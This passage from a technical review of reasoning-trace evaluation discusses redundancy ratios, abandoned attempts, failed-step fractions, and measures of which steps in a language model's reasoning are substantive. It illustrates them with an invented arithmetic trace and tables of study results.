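There are also backward links from a correction, check or alternative to the earlier step it concerns, so these graphs can contain loops. To find the shortest effective path, the program ignores the backward links and lists every route from the start to a correct answer. Starting with the shortest, it has GPT-5 decide whether the answer follows from the steps on that route alone, and it stops at the first route that passes. The redundancy ratio is

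R = (|V| − L) / |V|

where |V| is the number of steps in the trace and L is the number on the shortest effective path.

In the invented trace, one shortcut would lead from paragraph 1 to paragraph 3, skipping the list, and another from paragraph 9 to paragraph 11, skipping the check. The path has nine steps, so R = (11 − 9)/11, or about 18%. No shortcut skips "That is slow. Factor instead", so the path still includes it, although the derivation doesn't need it.

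A shortest path works here only because the edges follow the order of the text. In a true dependency graph, the path 1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11 would reach the answer but skip paragraphs 5 and 7, which the answer also depends on. An evaluator with a dependency graph has to collect all the ancestors of the answer, as Zhang and colleagues do.

Li and colleagues applied the method to 21 models on 896 problems in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. The table gives averages for five of them. The redundancy ratio is an average over individual traces, so it doesn't equal the ratio of the averages in the other columns.

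| Model | Tokens | Steps | Steps on shortest path | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 6,955 | 181.2 | 46.8 | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,313 | 149.8 | 12.4 | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 451 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 36.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,080 | 21.5 | 9.1 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4,160 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 33.3% |

Redundant steps tended to occur near the end of a trace. DeepSeek-R1 also returned repeatedly to the same steps. In each of its graphs, the step with the most incoming links had 6.8 on average, compared with 2.1 for Gemini 3 Pro.

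The comparison between open and closed models is doubtful, however. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 29 tokens per step and Gemini 3 Pro about 390, a difference too large to be explained by style. Google's and Anthropic's models return summaries of their reasoning, so the graphs for Gemini and Claude may describe summaries instead of traces. Gemini's token counts may also include reasoning that Google does not release.

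The 78.0% for DeepSeek-R1 is also much higher than in DeltaBench, where the model's share of redundant sections was below the 27% average. The two studies used different problems, but their definitions of redundancy probably matter more. A DeltaBench section is useful if it can help to reach the right answer, while Li and colleagues count every step off the shortest path as redundant. A section with one essential step and nine dispensable ones would be useful under DeltaBench's definition and 90% redundant under Li and colleagues'.

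### Where the links come from

A tree with misplaced branches can still predict correct answers, and experts can agree that one trace is better without looking at any links. CoTJudger's final check comes closer to testing the structure, because GPT-5 judges whether the remaining steps are enough. But GPT-5 may supply a missing step itself and not report the gap. If the path omitted paragraph 5, GPT-5 could supply the fact that one of two consecutive integers is even, and might accept the path. Li and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-5 as a possible source of bias.

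A more direct test would have two people independently choose the parents of each step, measure how often they agree, and compare the program's choices with theirs. They would first have to agree on what a link means. In the invented trace, the answer depends on the link from paragraph 5 to paragraph 9, but the model never wrote that its count relied on parity. An annotator who records only what the model wrote would leave the link out, while one who reconstructs the proof would add it. The second approach is risky for an evaluator looking for gaps in the reasoning, because it can make an incomplete argument look complete.

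Connecting words can also suggest false links. The condition on n in paragraph 6 follows from the problem and the factoring in paragraph 4, but the paragraph starts with "So", as if it followed from paragraph 5. A language model that relies on transition words could easily make paragraph 5 the only parent of paragraph 6. The two sub-problems would then become a single chain, and the merge would disappear. CoTJudger includes the link from paragraph 5 to paragraph 6 automatically because the paragraphs are adjacent.

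Missing links are just as hard to spot. Zhang and colleagues print the graph of a trace about inverting a function that contains a logarithm. The graph is a tree of ten nodes, each with at most one parent. The last node reaches the same formula as an earlier branch, but its parent is the first node. The model may have derived the formula a second time, independently, or it may have reused the earlier work and the program missed the link. The summaries don't show which happened.

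### Showing the structure to a reader

A graph with a hundred nodes can be as hard to follow as the text it came from, so ReasonDiag, the tool that Chen and colleagues describe in *When the Chain Breaks*, displays a trace in two ways. An arc diagram shows how the steps are distributed and how errors spread between them. A hierarchical diagram shows the overall direction of the reasoning and the premises behind each conclusion. Some of the users they surveyed had found the links between premises and conclusions hard to follow in plain text.

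## Finding abandoned attempts

A dependency graph can show where a line of work stops, but not whether the model was right to stop there. The model may have found a mistake, or it may have dropped a method that would have worked. Abandoned attempts are also easy to confuse with errors that involve no change of method. The table separates four cases. Its first example comes from the invented trace, and the others show what the model could have written instead.

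| What happened | Example |
|---|---|
| A sound attempt, dropped | "The values are 2, 6, 12, 20, 30, 42. That is slow. Factor instead." |
| A wrong attempt, dropped | "Every even n works. But n = 4 gives 20, which 6 does not divide. Factor instead." |
| An error corrected in place | "There are 32 multiples of 3. No, 99 is 3 × 33, so there are 33." |
| An error never noticed | "There are 32 multiples of 3. 32 + 33 = 65. The answer is 65." |

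An unnoticed error has to end in a wrong answer, but a model can still answer correctly after abandoning an attempt, whether or not that attempt was sound. An abandoned attempt can read much the same in either case, so a reader has to follow the mathematics to tell which it was.

### Counting switches

The simplest detector searches for words such as "alternatively" or "wait". These words often introduce something smaller than a change of method, as most Backtracking segments in ReasonOps did.

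Researchers have nevertheless used switch words to measure underthinking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning that could still have succeeded. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) documented this kind of premature switch. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, describe it, the study counted switch words and also measured the share of tokens that a model spends after abandoning its first correct step. If a trace has T tokens and the model drops the correct line at token T̂, that share is

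U = (T − T̂) / T

Suppose a model drops a correct approach after 1,000 tokens and ends with a wrong answer after 5,000. Then U is 80%. If the model had dropped it after 4,000 tokens, U would be 20%, so the measure penalizes early switches most. Someone also has to judge which approach was correct, and the model might not have been able to finish an approach that had no errors so far.

### Asking whether the strategy changed

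A reader can look for the change of method itself, as DeltaBench's annotators did when they marked strategy shifts. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, automated this for more than a million traces. They wanted to know whether models have "Aha!" moments, in which a sudden change of strategy leads to the right answer. Their procedure has four steps:

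1. Extract the reasoning and cut it to 4,096 characters.
2. Search it for a phrase from a long list that includes "wait", "scratch that", "instead" and "dead end". If there is none, record no shift.
3. If there is one, have GPT-4o decide whether the model materially revised its plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis, switching method or resolving a contradiction.
4. If GPT-4o is unsure or its response is invalid, record no shift.

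The invented trace would probably count as a shift, because it contains "instead" and moves from listing to factoring. The procedure doesn't check whether the list would have worked, so it labels sound and wrong attempts the same way.

To check the phrase list, people read 100 responses that contained none of the phrases and found no shifts. This sample is too small to rule out that the list misses as many shifts as the full procedure finds. The responses came from Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, where the procedure found shifts in only 2.65% of traces. If 3% of the responses without a listed phrase contained a shift, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none.

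d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also had six volunteers read 20 traces and answer yes or no to whether the model's thinking changed.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the majority of volunteers | 90% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o and a single volunteer, on average | 76% | 0.51 |
| Two volunteers, on average | 70% | 0.42 |

GPT-4o agreed with individual volunteers slightly more than they agreed with each other, so the main difficulty may be the question rather than the annotator. But with only 20 traces, changing one verdict moves the highest agreement figure by five percentage points. The volunteers were also told to ignore small arithmetic fixes, while GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to count the correction of an earlier idea. Given "No, 99 is 3 × 33", a volunteer should clearly answer no, but GPT-4o could answer yes.

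Across all models and tasks, 6.31% of traces contained a shift. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44% of the time. Most of that gap comes from the mix of tasks, because about 83% of the shifts were in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. Comparing traces for the same problem and controlling for the randomness setting reduces that 18-point gap to about 8 points. The model evidently shifts more often on harder problems, but shifts are still associated with wrong answers after this adjustment. On cryptic crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often, though the difference was not statistically significant among traces for the same clue.

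d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reserve the term "Aha!" for a stricter pattern across training. The model must have failed the problem at every earlier checkpoint and rarely shifted while attempting it, and its traces with a shift must now do better than its traces overall. Only 1.79% of samples met these conditions.

Shifts may be more common in long traces. The mathematics prompt capped responses at 750 tokens, and 4,096 characters is around 1,000 tokens. Both are far less than reasoning models often write. The paper also gives two conflicting rates for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, at most 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table.

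### Tracking the state of the solution

Unlike these methods, ARBOR can determine whether the model should have dropped an attempt, because it records what the model has established so far and calculates whether a correct solution is still reachable. This limits it to tasks where a program can do that calculation. Li and colleagues used logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic), the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and PlanBench, in which the model must produce a sequence of actions such as moving blocks.

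In the first of ARBOR's three stages, the language model Qwen3.8-27B assigns each step one of seven operations and extracts the step's content in a fixed notation.

| Operation | What the step does |
|---|---|
| Derive | Adds a result |
| Assume | Opens a branch with a hypothesis |
| Verify | Records a verdict on a result |
| Prune | Closes a branch |
| Confirm | Commits to an answer |
| Restate | Repeats a result without deriving it |
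| Meta | Adds no content |

An ordinary program then applies the steps in order to a tree. Each node holds a result and everything established on the way to it. In one 24 Game trace, the model calculated (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) = 30 and rejected it, then wrote (2 × 3) × (2 + 3) = 30 three steps later. The program matched both to the same node and recorded a repetition, even though the strings differ.

In the last stage, fixed rules compare each step with the tree as it stood before that step. They look for eleven types of failure:

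| Group | Type | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Re-Derivation | Derives a result again |
| | Derive-after-Prune | Derives something from a hypothesis it has rejected |
| | Redundant Re-Verification | Repeats a check although nothing relevant has changed |
| | Subgoal Churn | Sets the same subgoal again without having made progress |
| Underthinking | Branch Abandonment | Leaves a hypothesis that could still succeed |
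| | Subgoal Abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal and never completes it |
| | Post-Answer Attempt | Searches elsewhere or rechecks while holding a correct solution |
| Unsupported deduction | Premature Finalization | Commits to an answer that its results or the task contradict |
| | Infeasible Derivation | Derives something that its results do not permit |
| | False Rejection | Rejects a hypothesis that could still succeed, for a false reason |
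| | False Verdict | Records a check result that its own results contradict |

ARBOR treats leaving a branch that can no longer succeed as a justified switch, not a failure. It can therefore distinguish a sound attempt from a wrong one even when the model abandons both with the same words.

But a sound method isn't always worth finishing. Although ARBOR can't handle open-ended mathematics, by its definition of underthinking the model in the invented trace was wrong to drop the list, which would have led to 66 after another 94 values. Most readers would call the switch to factoring sensible because it saved nearly all of that work.

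### How well ARBOR's labels hold up

Li and colleagues tested the parser on 120 traces containing 46,984 steps. A stronger model produced the reference labels, other language models relabelled the steps independently, and a person settled the disagreements. The parser scored at least 89% on every task, using a measure that ignores mix-ups that don't affect the tree. The researchers had used the same traces to develop the parser, so it might do worse on new ones.

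Four natural language processing researchers read flagged steps and judged whether each matched its failure label. The table compares ARBOR with simpler detectors. Precision is the share of a method's flagged steps that the researchers confirmed, and recall is the share of all confirmed steps that the method found.

| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch or Subgoal Abandonment | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
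| | Switch words | 27% | 62% |
| Post-Answer Attempt | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| | Redundancy after the answer | 11% | 13% |
| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |

ARBOR was much better at finding unsupported deductions and attempts made after a correct answer. For abandonment, however, the researchers confirmed 14 of ARBOR's 44 decided cases, compared with 12 of 44 for switch words.

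Li and colleagues explain that a reader can rarely tell from the text whether a branch was still viable. The researchers saw ARBOR's calculation for eleven abandonment cases they had been unable to decide. They then decided nine and agreed with ARBOR on seven of those. A program that has parsed a puzzle correctly should judge viability better than a person reading an excerpt, so some of the rejected labels may be right. Still, this test provides little independent support for ARBOR's abandonment labels.

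The same calculations are evidence against using switch words to measure underthinking. In half of the switches that these words marked, the model left a branch that could no longer succeed. Some systems penalize the words to make models persist, but this would discourage justified switches about as often as premature ones.

The main results come from Qwen3-8B. After adjusting for task and length, the odds of a wrong answer were 1.07 times as high for traces with Branch Abandonment and 1.24 times as high for traces with Subgoal Abandonment, so abandonment made little difference to accuracy. However, the work elsewhere that followed used many tokens, typically 21% of the trace's total after a Branch Abandonment and 47% after a Subgoal Abandonment.

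Infeasible Derivations hurt accuracy more, with 2.9 times the odds of a wrong answer, and the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of them. False Rejections mostly wasted tokens, because the model returned to the rejected branch only 5% of the time.

### The failed-step fraction

In mathematics, a program can rarely calculate whether an attempt could have succeeded. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much of a trace the model abandoned. The study covers ten reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several sizes of Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 300 US competition problems from the HARP dataset and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

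They started with two labels. A program split the traces at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check", and Llama 4 Maverick labelled each piece after reading the five pieces on either side:

- Progress moves the reasoning forward and produces information that later steps rely on.
- Review reads, checks, restates, deletes or rewinds existing material.

The review ratio is the share of a trace's characters that fall in review pieces. Feng and colleagues labelled 30 traces themselves, and the model agreed with them about 90% of the time. Most of its mistakes were labelling review as progress, so it labelled 55% of the text as review, while they labelled 64%. The review ratio is therefore probably too low.

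These labels don't identify abandoned attempts. An attempt can move the reasoning forward until the model drops it, and a check can succeed without anything being abandoned. Feng and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, turn each trace into a graph. The prompt asked for one node per step, with successful steps in blue and failed attempts in pink. An edge means that a later step uses information from an earlier one, and a new attempt branches off from the point where it starts, not from the dead end before it. The failed-step fraction is

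FSF = number of failed nodes / number of all nodes

"Failed" is a misleading name. Feng and colleagues state in a footnote that it means a branch was abandoned, not that its steps were incorrect. A trace can reach a wrong answer with an FSF of zero if the model never changes course, and a sound attempt counts as failed once the model drops it. But the main graph prompt asks for "failed attempts" without explaining this, so Claude may sometimes have marked steps because they were wrong. All of its graphs compiled, but this shows only that the code was valid. The study compares its progress and review labels with human labels but reports no such comparison for the failed nodes.

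The invented trace shows how much the fraction depends on the choice of steps and on the meaning of "abandoned".

| Choice | Failed nodes | All nodes | FSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 2 and 3 count as abandoned | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Only paragraph 2 does | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| Each top-level section is one node | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| The list is not abandoned, because paragraph 10 uses it | 0 | 11 | 0% |

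Each of these choices is defensible, so comparing FSF between studies is risky unless they divide traces the same way. FSF can still be useful within a study that treats every trace alike.

### Do abandoned attempts cause wrong answers?

Hard problems could produce both more abandoned attempts and more wrong answers, which was a weakness of the correlations in ThinkARM and LCoT2Tree. Feng and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing traces for the same question. They subtracted the question's average FSF from each trace's FSF, did the same for correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and correlated the two differences. For example, if the average FSF for a question is 0.20, a trace with an FSF of 0.30 counts as +0.10. They left out questions that a model always or never answered correctly.

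A higher FSF correlated with lower accuracy for all ten models on both datasets. Longer traces and higher review ratios also tended to correlate with wrong answers, but less consistently, and for Claude 3.7 on mathematics a higher review ratio correlated with right answers. The correlations were most consistent on the harder competition problems. Where the first failed step appeared made little or no difference.

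Feng and colleagues then had each model produce 64 traces for every problem in AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, and selected the trace with the lowest FSF. On AIME, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% compared with choosing at random, although the paper's introduction gives the gain as up to 10%. Selecting by FSF improved every model's accuracy on both benchmarks and generally worked better than selecting by length or review ratio.

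This shows only that FSF predicts correctness, although they call it causal evidence. A trace that starts badly may contain more abandoned attempts and also be more likely to end in a wrong answer, even if the attempts themselves do no harm. Claude may also have marked steps as failed more often when it judged the reasoning to be wrong, although it was not given the correct answers and was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics.

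In a second, more direct test of causation, Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b and cut each one off after an abandoned branch. They had the model continue eight times from each of three versions: the text with the branch, the text without it, and the text with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

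| Model | Branch edited | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the abandoned branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that such a branch continues to bias a model's reasoning after the model backtracks. Replacing the branch with a summary usually kept most of the gain, so length may be part of the problem. But for the first branch in gpt-oss-120b's traces, a summary kept almost none of the gain.

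The true effect is probably smaller, because all of these traces ended in wrong answers. Even if abandoned branches help as often as they hurt, the ones that hurt would be more common in wrong traces, so removing branches from those traces would look beneficial. Repeating the experiment on randomly chosen traces would avoid this problem. It would also be useful to compare the results with removing a passage of the same length that the model had not abandoned, since going back to an earlier point may help regardless of what came after it.

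ARBOR's results seem to conflict with this, because traces with abandoned branches had nearly normal odds of a wrong answer. But ARBOR counted only attempts that could still have succeeded, and it adjusted for trace length. FSF also includes attempts that were bound to fail, and those may mislead the model more later. The tasks were different too, so both findings could be right.

Ruling out possibilities can also be essential to the reasoning. A doctor reaches a diagnosis partly by rejecting other explanations, and a proof by cases may have to show that some cases are impossible. Marking these steps as failed would penalize a model for being thorough. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence, rewarding them for covering the evidence and for reasoning from it towards an explanation. Average accuracy on new tasks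 rose by 7.4 points. In the one model whose traces they analysed, backtracking and the elimination of rival explanations also increased, although the training did not reward either directly. This suggests that a low FSF is a poor target for tasks like these, although it doesn't show that backtracking caused the gain.

### Errors inside abandoned attempts

If a model makes an error in one attempt, abandons that attempt and then solves the problem correctly another way, an evaluator checking whether the final argument is sound can ignore the error. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a verifier on this principle. A language model first condenses the trace into a list of the steps that contribute to the final answer, leaving out trial and error, recalculations and assumptions later overturned. The verifier then checks the list and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1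 if there is none.

Corrected errors don't count against a solution when the verifier checks a faithful summary, because the summary leaves them out. For example, "There are 32 multiples of 3. No, 99 is 3 × 33, so there are 33" becomes "There are 33 multiples of 3". First-error scoring of the full trace would mark this solution wrong at 32, even though that number doesn't appear in the final argument. If the model never corrects the mistake, 32 stays in the summary and the verifier can catch it.

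The shorter text also made it practical for experts to label more than 40,000 solutions. On a test set of 2,200 of these, OPV's 32B model scored an F1 of 83.1 when deciding, without reference answers, whether a solution contained an error. The much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 76.3. When the models also had to identify the exact step containing the error, their scores fell to 74.7 and 67.3.

The risk is that the summariser will repair the argument, as a segmenter may when it copies a trace. It would help here too if the summariser returned only the positions of the steps to keep, so that the verifier reads the original wording.

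Summaries are also unsuitable for measuring how often a model makes mistakes or how well it recovers from them. To measure these, an evaluator has to keep the whole trace and record, for each error, whether the model abandoned the attempt, corrected the error in place or continued without addressing it.

An error in an abandoned attempt can also matter if the model returns to that material later. Suppose the list in paragraph 2 of the invented trace had given 14 instead of 12 for n = 3. The factoring argument and the answer would still be right, but the check in paragraph 10 would seem to disprove a correct rule, because 14 is not divisible by 6.

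## Deciding which steps are substantive

The steps left after an evaluator sets aside the abandoned attempts differ greatly in importance. In the invented trace, they include the factoring in paragraph 4, the divisibility argument in paragraph 6, the addition in paragraph 9 and the check in paragraph 10. If all four count equally, a model can raise its share of correct steps by writing out more additions.

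A step is substantive if it adds something that the solution needs and that a competent reader would not fill in on their own. Researchers have tested for this in at least five ways, which often give different results for the same step.

### What a reader would supply

People writing proofs leave out whatever they expect the reader to fill in. A proof-checking program needs an exact version of this standard to decide which lines to accept without further detail. Martin Davis's *Obvious Logical Inferences* (1981) proposes that an inference is obvious if its proof uses each general rule no more than once. Piotr Rudnicki's *Obvious Inferences* (1987) offers another definition, intended for proof checkers used in teaching logic and mathematics.

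Davis's test gives odd results for the invented trace. Paragraph 4 counts as obvious because it uses the distributive law once. Paragraph 6 also counts as obvious if the reader knows that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors, since the argument uses that rule once. But "33 + 33 = 66" doesn't count as obvious, because the basic axioms of arithmetic define addition by x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, and reaching 66 takes 33 uses of that rule. The check in paragraph 10 applies one rule to four numbers, so it would have to count as four inferences.

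Proof checkers can avoid the problem with addition by handling arithmetic separately. The larger problem is that Davis's test measures how easily someone can confirm a line, which may have little to do with how hard the line was to find. Almost anyone who knows algebra can confirm that n² + n = n(n+1), but some would not have thought of factoring.

Work on mathematics tutoring assumes that the right step size depends on the student. In *Presenting Proofs with Adapted Granularity* (2009), Marvin Schiller and Christoph Benzmüller used machine learning to extract a model of step size from example proofs, then generated other proofs at that level of detail. Such a model can take into account how many inferences a step combines and whether the student already knows the concepts. A tutor might accept paragraphs 4 to 9 as a single step from a university student, but ask a beginner to explain why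 3 has to divide n or n + 1.

An evaluator who uses this criterion therefore has to specify the reader. "A competent reader" could mean a schoolchild or a number theorist, and paragraph 6 is substantive for only one of them.

### What later steps use

The structural criterion uses the dependency graph instead of a reader's judgment. A step is substantive if later steps use its result. Paragraphs 4, 6 and 9 pass because the answer depends on them, and paragraph 10 fails because nothing uses it.

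This gives the same result for every reader, but it can't separate the addition from the factoring. Counting all the later steps that depend on each step, directly or indirectly, seems to help. The count is seven for paragraph 4, five for paragraph 6, one for paragraph 9 and none for paragraph 10. But paragraph 1, which only restates the problem, has the highest count, at ten.

The criterion also depends on accurate links between sentences. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to label each sentence of a trace and list the earlier sentences it uses. The instructions were to be conservative about links, but also to make the list as comprehensive as possible and to include a path from earlier sentences to the final answer. If a model reasons at length and then guesses, an annotator following the last instruction will connect the guess to reasoning that the model didn't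 use.

### What annotators call redundant

The next option is to ask people directly whether a step makes progress. ReasonEval, a pair of scores from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), was an early attempt to automate this judgment. It builds on PRM800K, whose annotators could label a step positive, neutral or negative. A model trained on these labels estimates the probability of each one, and the scores for a step are

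validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 to paragraph 10, the paragraph's validity is the sum of the first two, 0.95, and its redundancy is the second, 0.35. A whole solution takes the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any of its steps, so one unnecessary remark can give an otherwise concise solution a high redundancy score.

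Separating the two scores improved on a single correctness label, but the neutral label wasn't designed to mean "redundant". PRM800K's annotators also used it for ambiguous steps, such as valid but slightly misleading ones. Later annotation schemes measure usefulness more directly. In DeltaBench, annotators labeled 27% of sections redundant. The results still depend on how a scheme classifies checks. Feng and colleagues, for example, use two labels, progress and review, and count every check as review.

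### What makes the correct answer more likely

Other researchers measure progress with the model's own probabilities. In *Stepwise Penalization*, Li and colleagues take the trace up to the end of each step and calculate how probable the model finds the correct answer at that point:

ℓ_k = (1/|a\*|) log p(a\* | x, s_1, …, s_k)

Here x is the problem, s_1 to s_k are the steps so far, and a\* is the correct answer, which has |a\*| tokens. The score before any reasoning is ℓ_0. Step k then earns

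Δ_k = max(0, ℓ_k − max_{j<k} ℓ_j)

A step earns credit only for the amount by which it raises the score above the previous best. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and calls the best score so far a "historical watermark".

The next table applies the formula to the six sections of the invented trace. The log-probabilities are made-up values for a single-token answer, and they start from −5.

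| Section | Log-probability afterwards | Probability of 66 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the problem | −5 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Listing values | −5 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Finding which n work | −2 | 13.5% | 3 |
| Counting them | −0.1 | 90.5% | 1.9 |
| Checking the rule | −0.1 | 90.5% | 0 |
| Answering | −0.1 | 90.5% | 0 |

The check gets no credit because the model was already nearly certain. The gains add up to 4.9, the difference between the best score and the starting score, and Wang and colleagues prove that this always holds. A model therefore can't increase its total credit by making a detour and recovering. If its score fell from −2 to −4 during a detour and then returned to −2, a simple difference would credit the return with 2, while this formula credits it with 0.

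The ranking depends on the scale, however. The factoring section has the largest gain in log-probability, but it raises the probability itself by only 13 percentage points, compared with 77 for the count. *Stepwise Penalization* reports as one of its main findings that only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5. Li and colleagues describe that gain as a change in probability, so a step that takes a model from almost no chance to a small chance would not be among the 4%, even if it contained the main idea.

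The credit each step gets also depends on where the boundaries fall. The factoring and the divisibility argument together earn 3 points, and the formula can't split those points unless a step boundary separates the two. Li and colleagues divide traces by token budget, so one of their steps could easily contain both the decisive line and a page of routine work.

An evaluator also needs to know the correct answer, and a step can make that answer more likely without proving anything. Writing "about two thirds of the numbers should work" would have made 66 much more likely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not reward correctness, and they combine it with a separate reward for the right final answer.

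Both groups used the gains for training. Li and colleagues gave the largest length penalties to the steps with the smallest gains. A 1.5B model trained this way wrote responses that were 64.3% shorter on average, and its accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. Wang and colleagues' full method outperformed outcome-only training on all eight of their task-specific benchmarks, though each comparison came from a single run. These results suggest that the gains are useful for training, but they don't show that any particular low-gain step was unnecessary, because the trained models write new traces.

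### What changes the chance of success

The likelihood measure gives the answer's probability if the model stopped immediately. In rollouts, the model continues to the end, so they can also measure the value of a step that only prepares for later work.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, set out the definitions. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the value V(x) of a partial trace x is the model's chance of finishing it correctly. Q(x, y) is that chance once the model has added step y, and the advantage of the step is

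A(x, y) = Q(x, y) − V(x)

A step's advantage depends on what else the model might have written, even when the mathematics in the step is the same. Suppose that after "Factor instead" the model writes n² + n = n(n+1) in half of its rollouts. It succeeds in 80% of those and in 40% of the others, so V before the factoring is 60% and the factoring has an advantage of 20 percentage points. If the model always wrote the factoring, V would already be 80% and the same step would have an advantage of zero.

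In the Apple study *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) track the chance of success, which they call the "potential", through whole traces. For each of the 30 problems in AIME-2024, they sampled 128 responses from each of six models. They kept each model's correct responses to problems it didn't always solve, cut each response into 20 pieces, and estimated the potential at each cut from 128 rollouts.

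The table shows how often the potential behaved in four ways:

- **Insight:** it rose by at least 40 percentage points from one piece to the next, not counting the last two.
- **Tangent:** it fell by at least 30 points, possibly over several pieces.
- **Late spike:** it was still below 5% just before the end.
- **Steady:** it never fell by more than 10 points in one piece.

| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.1-70B | Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | Qwen3-32B (reasoning) |
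|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 40% | 62% | 46% | 37% | 55% | 36% |
| Tangent | 5% | 9.5% | 33% | 40% | 41% | 18% |
| Late spike | 20% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Steady | 45% | 42% | 15% | 17% | 15% | 36% |

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. That seems plausible, but some of the rise in potential comes from keeping only correct responses. They prove that the average potential of correct responses can never fall as the trace gets longer. Even if a model chose its answer by tossing a coin, the potential of the correct responses would jump from 50% to 100% at the toss. They attribute most late spikes in potential to this kind of luck. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without raising the potential, then output the right answer along with a statement that it was a guess.

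The sharp rises also don't always match human ideas of difficulty, so this measure can mark a step as decisive when a reader would consider it trivial. In one example, a small Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for the first unknown, which barely raised its potential. The potential rose much more during the easier work of substituting that value to find the second unknown and adding the two. In another example, the potential jumped at an arithmetic step that the model often got wrong, although it had reliably done harder arithmetic just before.

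A step with a flat potential may still be necessary. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that the model can always do but still needs to do. The addition in paragraph 9 would probably be a smaller example.

They also tested how much one model's reasoning helps another. Qwen3-0.6B became much more accurate on AIME-2025 when it continued from part of a trace by Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-20B, and the first 20% of the trace was enough for a significant gain. Rollouts from a weaker model could therefore serve as a version of the reader's criterion, where a step is substantive if it helps the weaker model.

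### Replacing a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues measured the importance of each sentence in reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

One study compared two tests. In the first, researchers interrupted the model before and after each sentence, made it give a final answer 100 times, and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. Sentences containing calculations had the largest effect.

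The second test works as follows:

1. Generate 100 rollouts that continue from the sentence.
2. Generate 100 that continue from just before it, so that the model writes something in its place.
3. From the second set, keep only the rollouts in which the replacement differs in meaning from the original sentence.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

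D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

where P(a) is the share of rollouts with a different sentence that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share for the original sentence. If 90% of rollouts reach 66 with "Factor instead" and 60% without it, and the rest all reach 65, D is about 0.31. The score shows only the size of the change, so a sentence that misleads the model can also score highly.

In this test, planning and uncertainty (which includes backtracking) had the largest effects, and calculations had much smaller ones. The two tests give different results because a calculation may bring the model close to an answer even though an earlier decision made that calculation almost inevitable. In paragraph 9, interrupting the model after "33 + 33 = 66" would show a large effect if the model hadn't yet worked out the total, but resampling would show almost none because the model would nearly always do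 the addition anyway.

The study's main example is a problem about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20. In sentence 13 it suggested converting the number to decimal instead, and its estimated accuracy rose sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, so the correct answer is 19. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 showed none of that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. In a summary of the study, Bogdan and Macar add that people who judge importance by reading a trace will often miss the sentences that matter most.

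Twenty traces from one model are a small basis for general claims about sentence types, although Bogdan and colleagues also applied their methods to other models. The choice of problems also matters, because few sentences could change a model's answer to a problem it nearly always solves.

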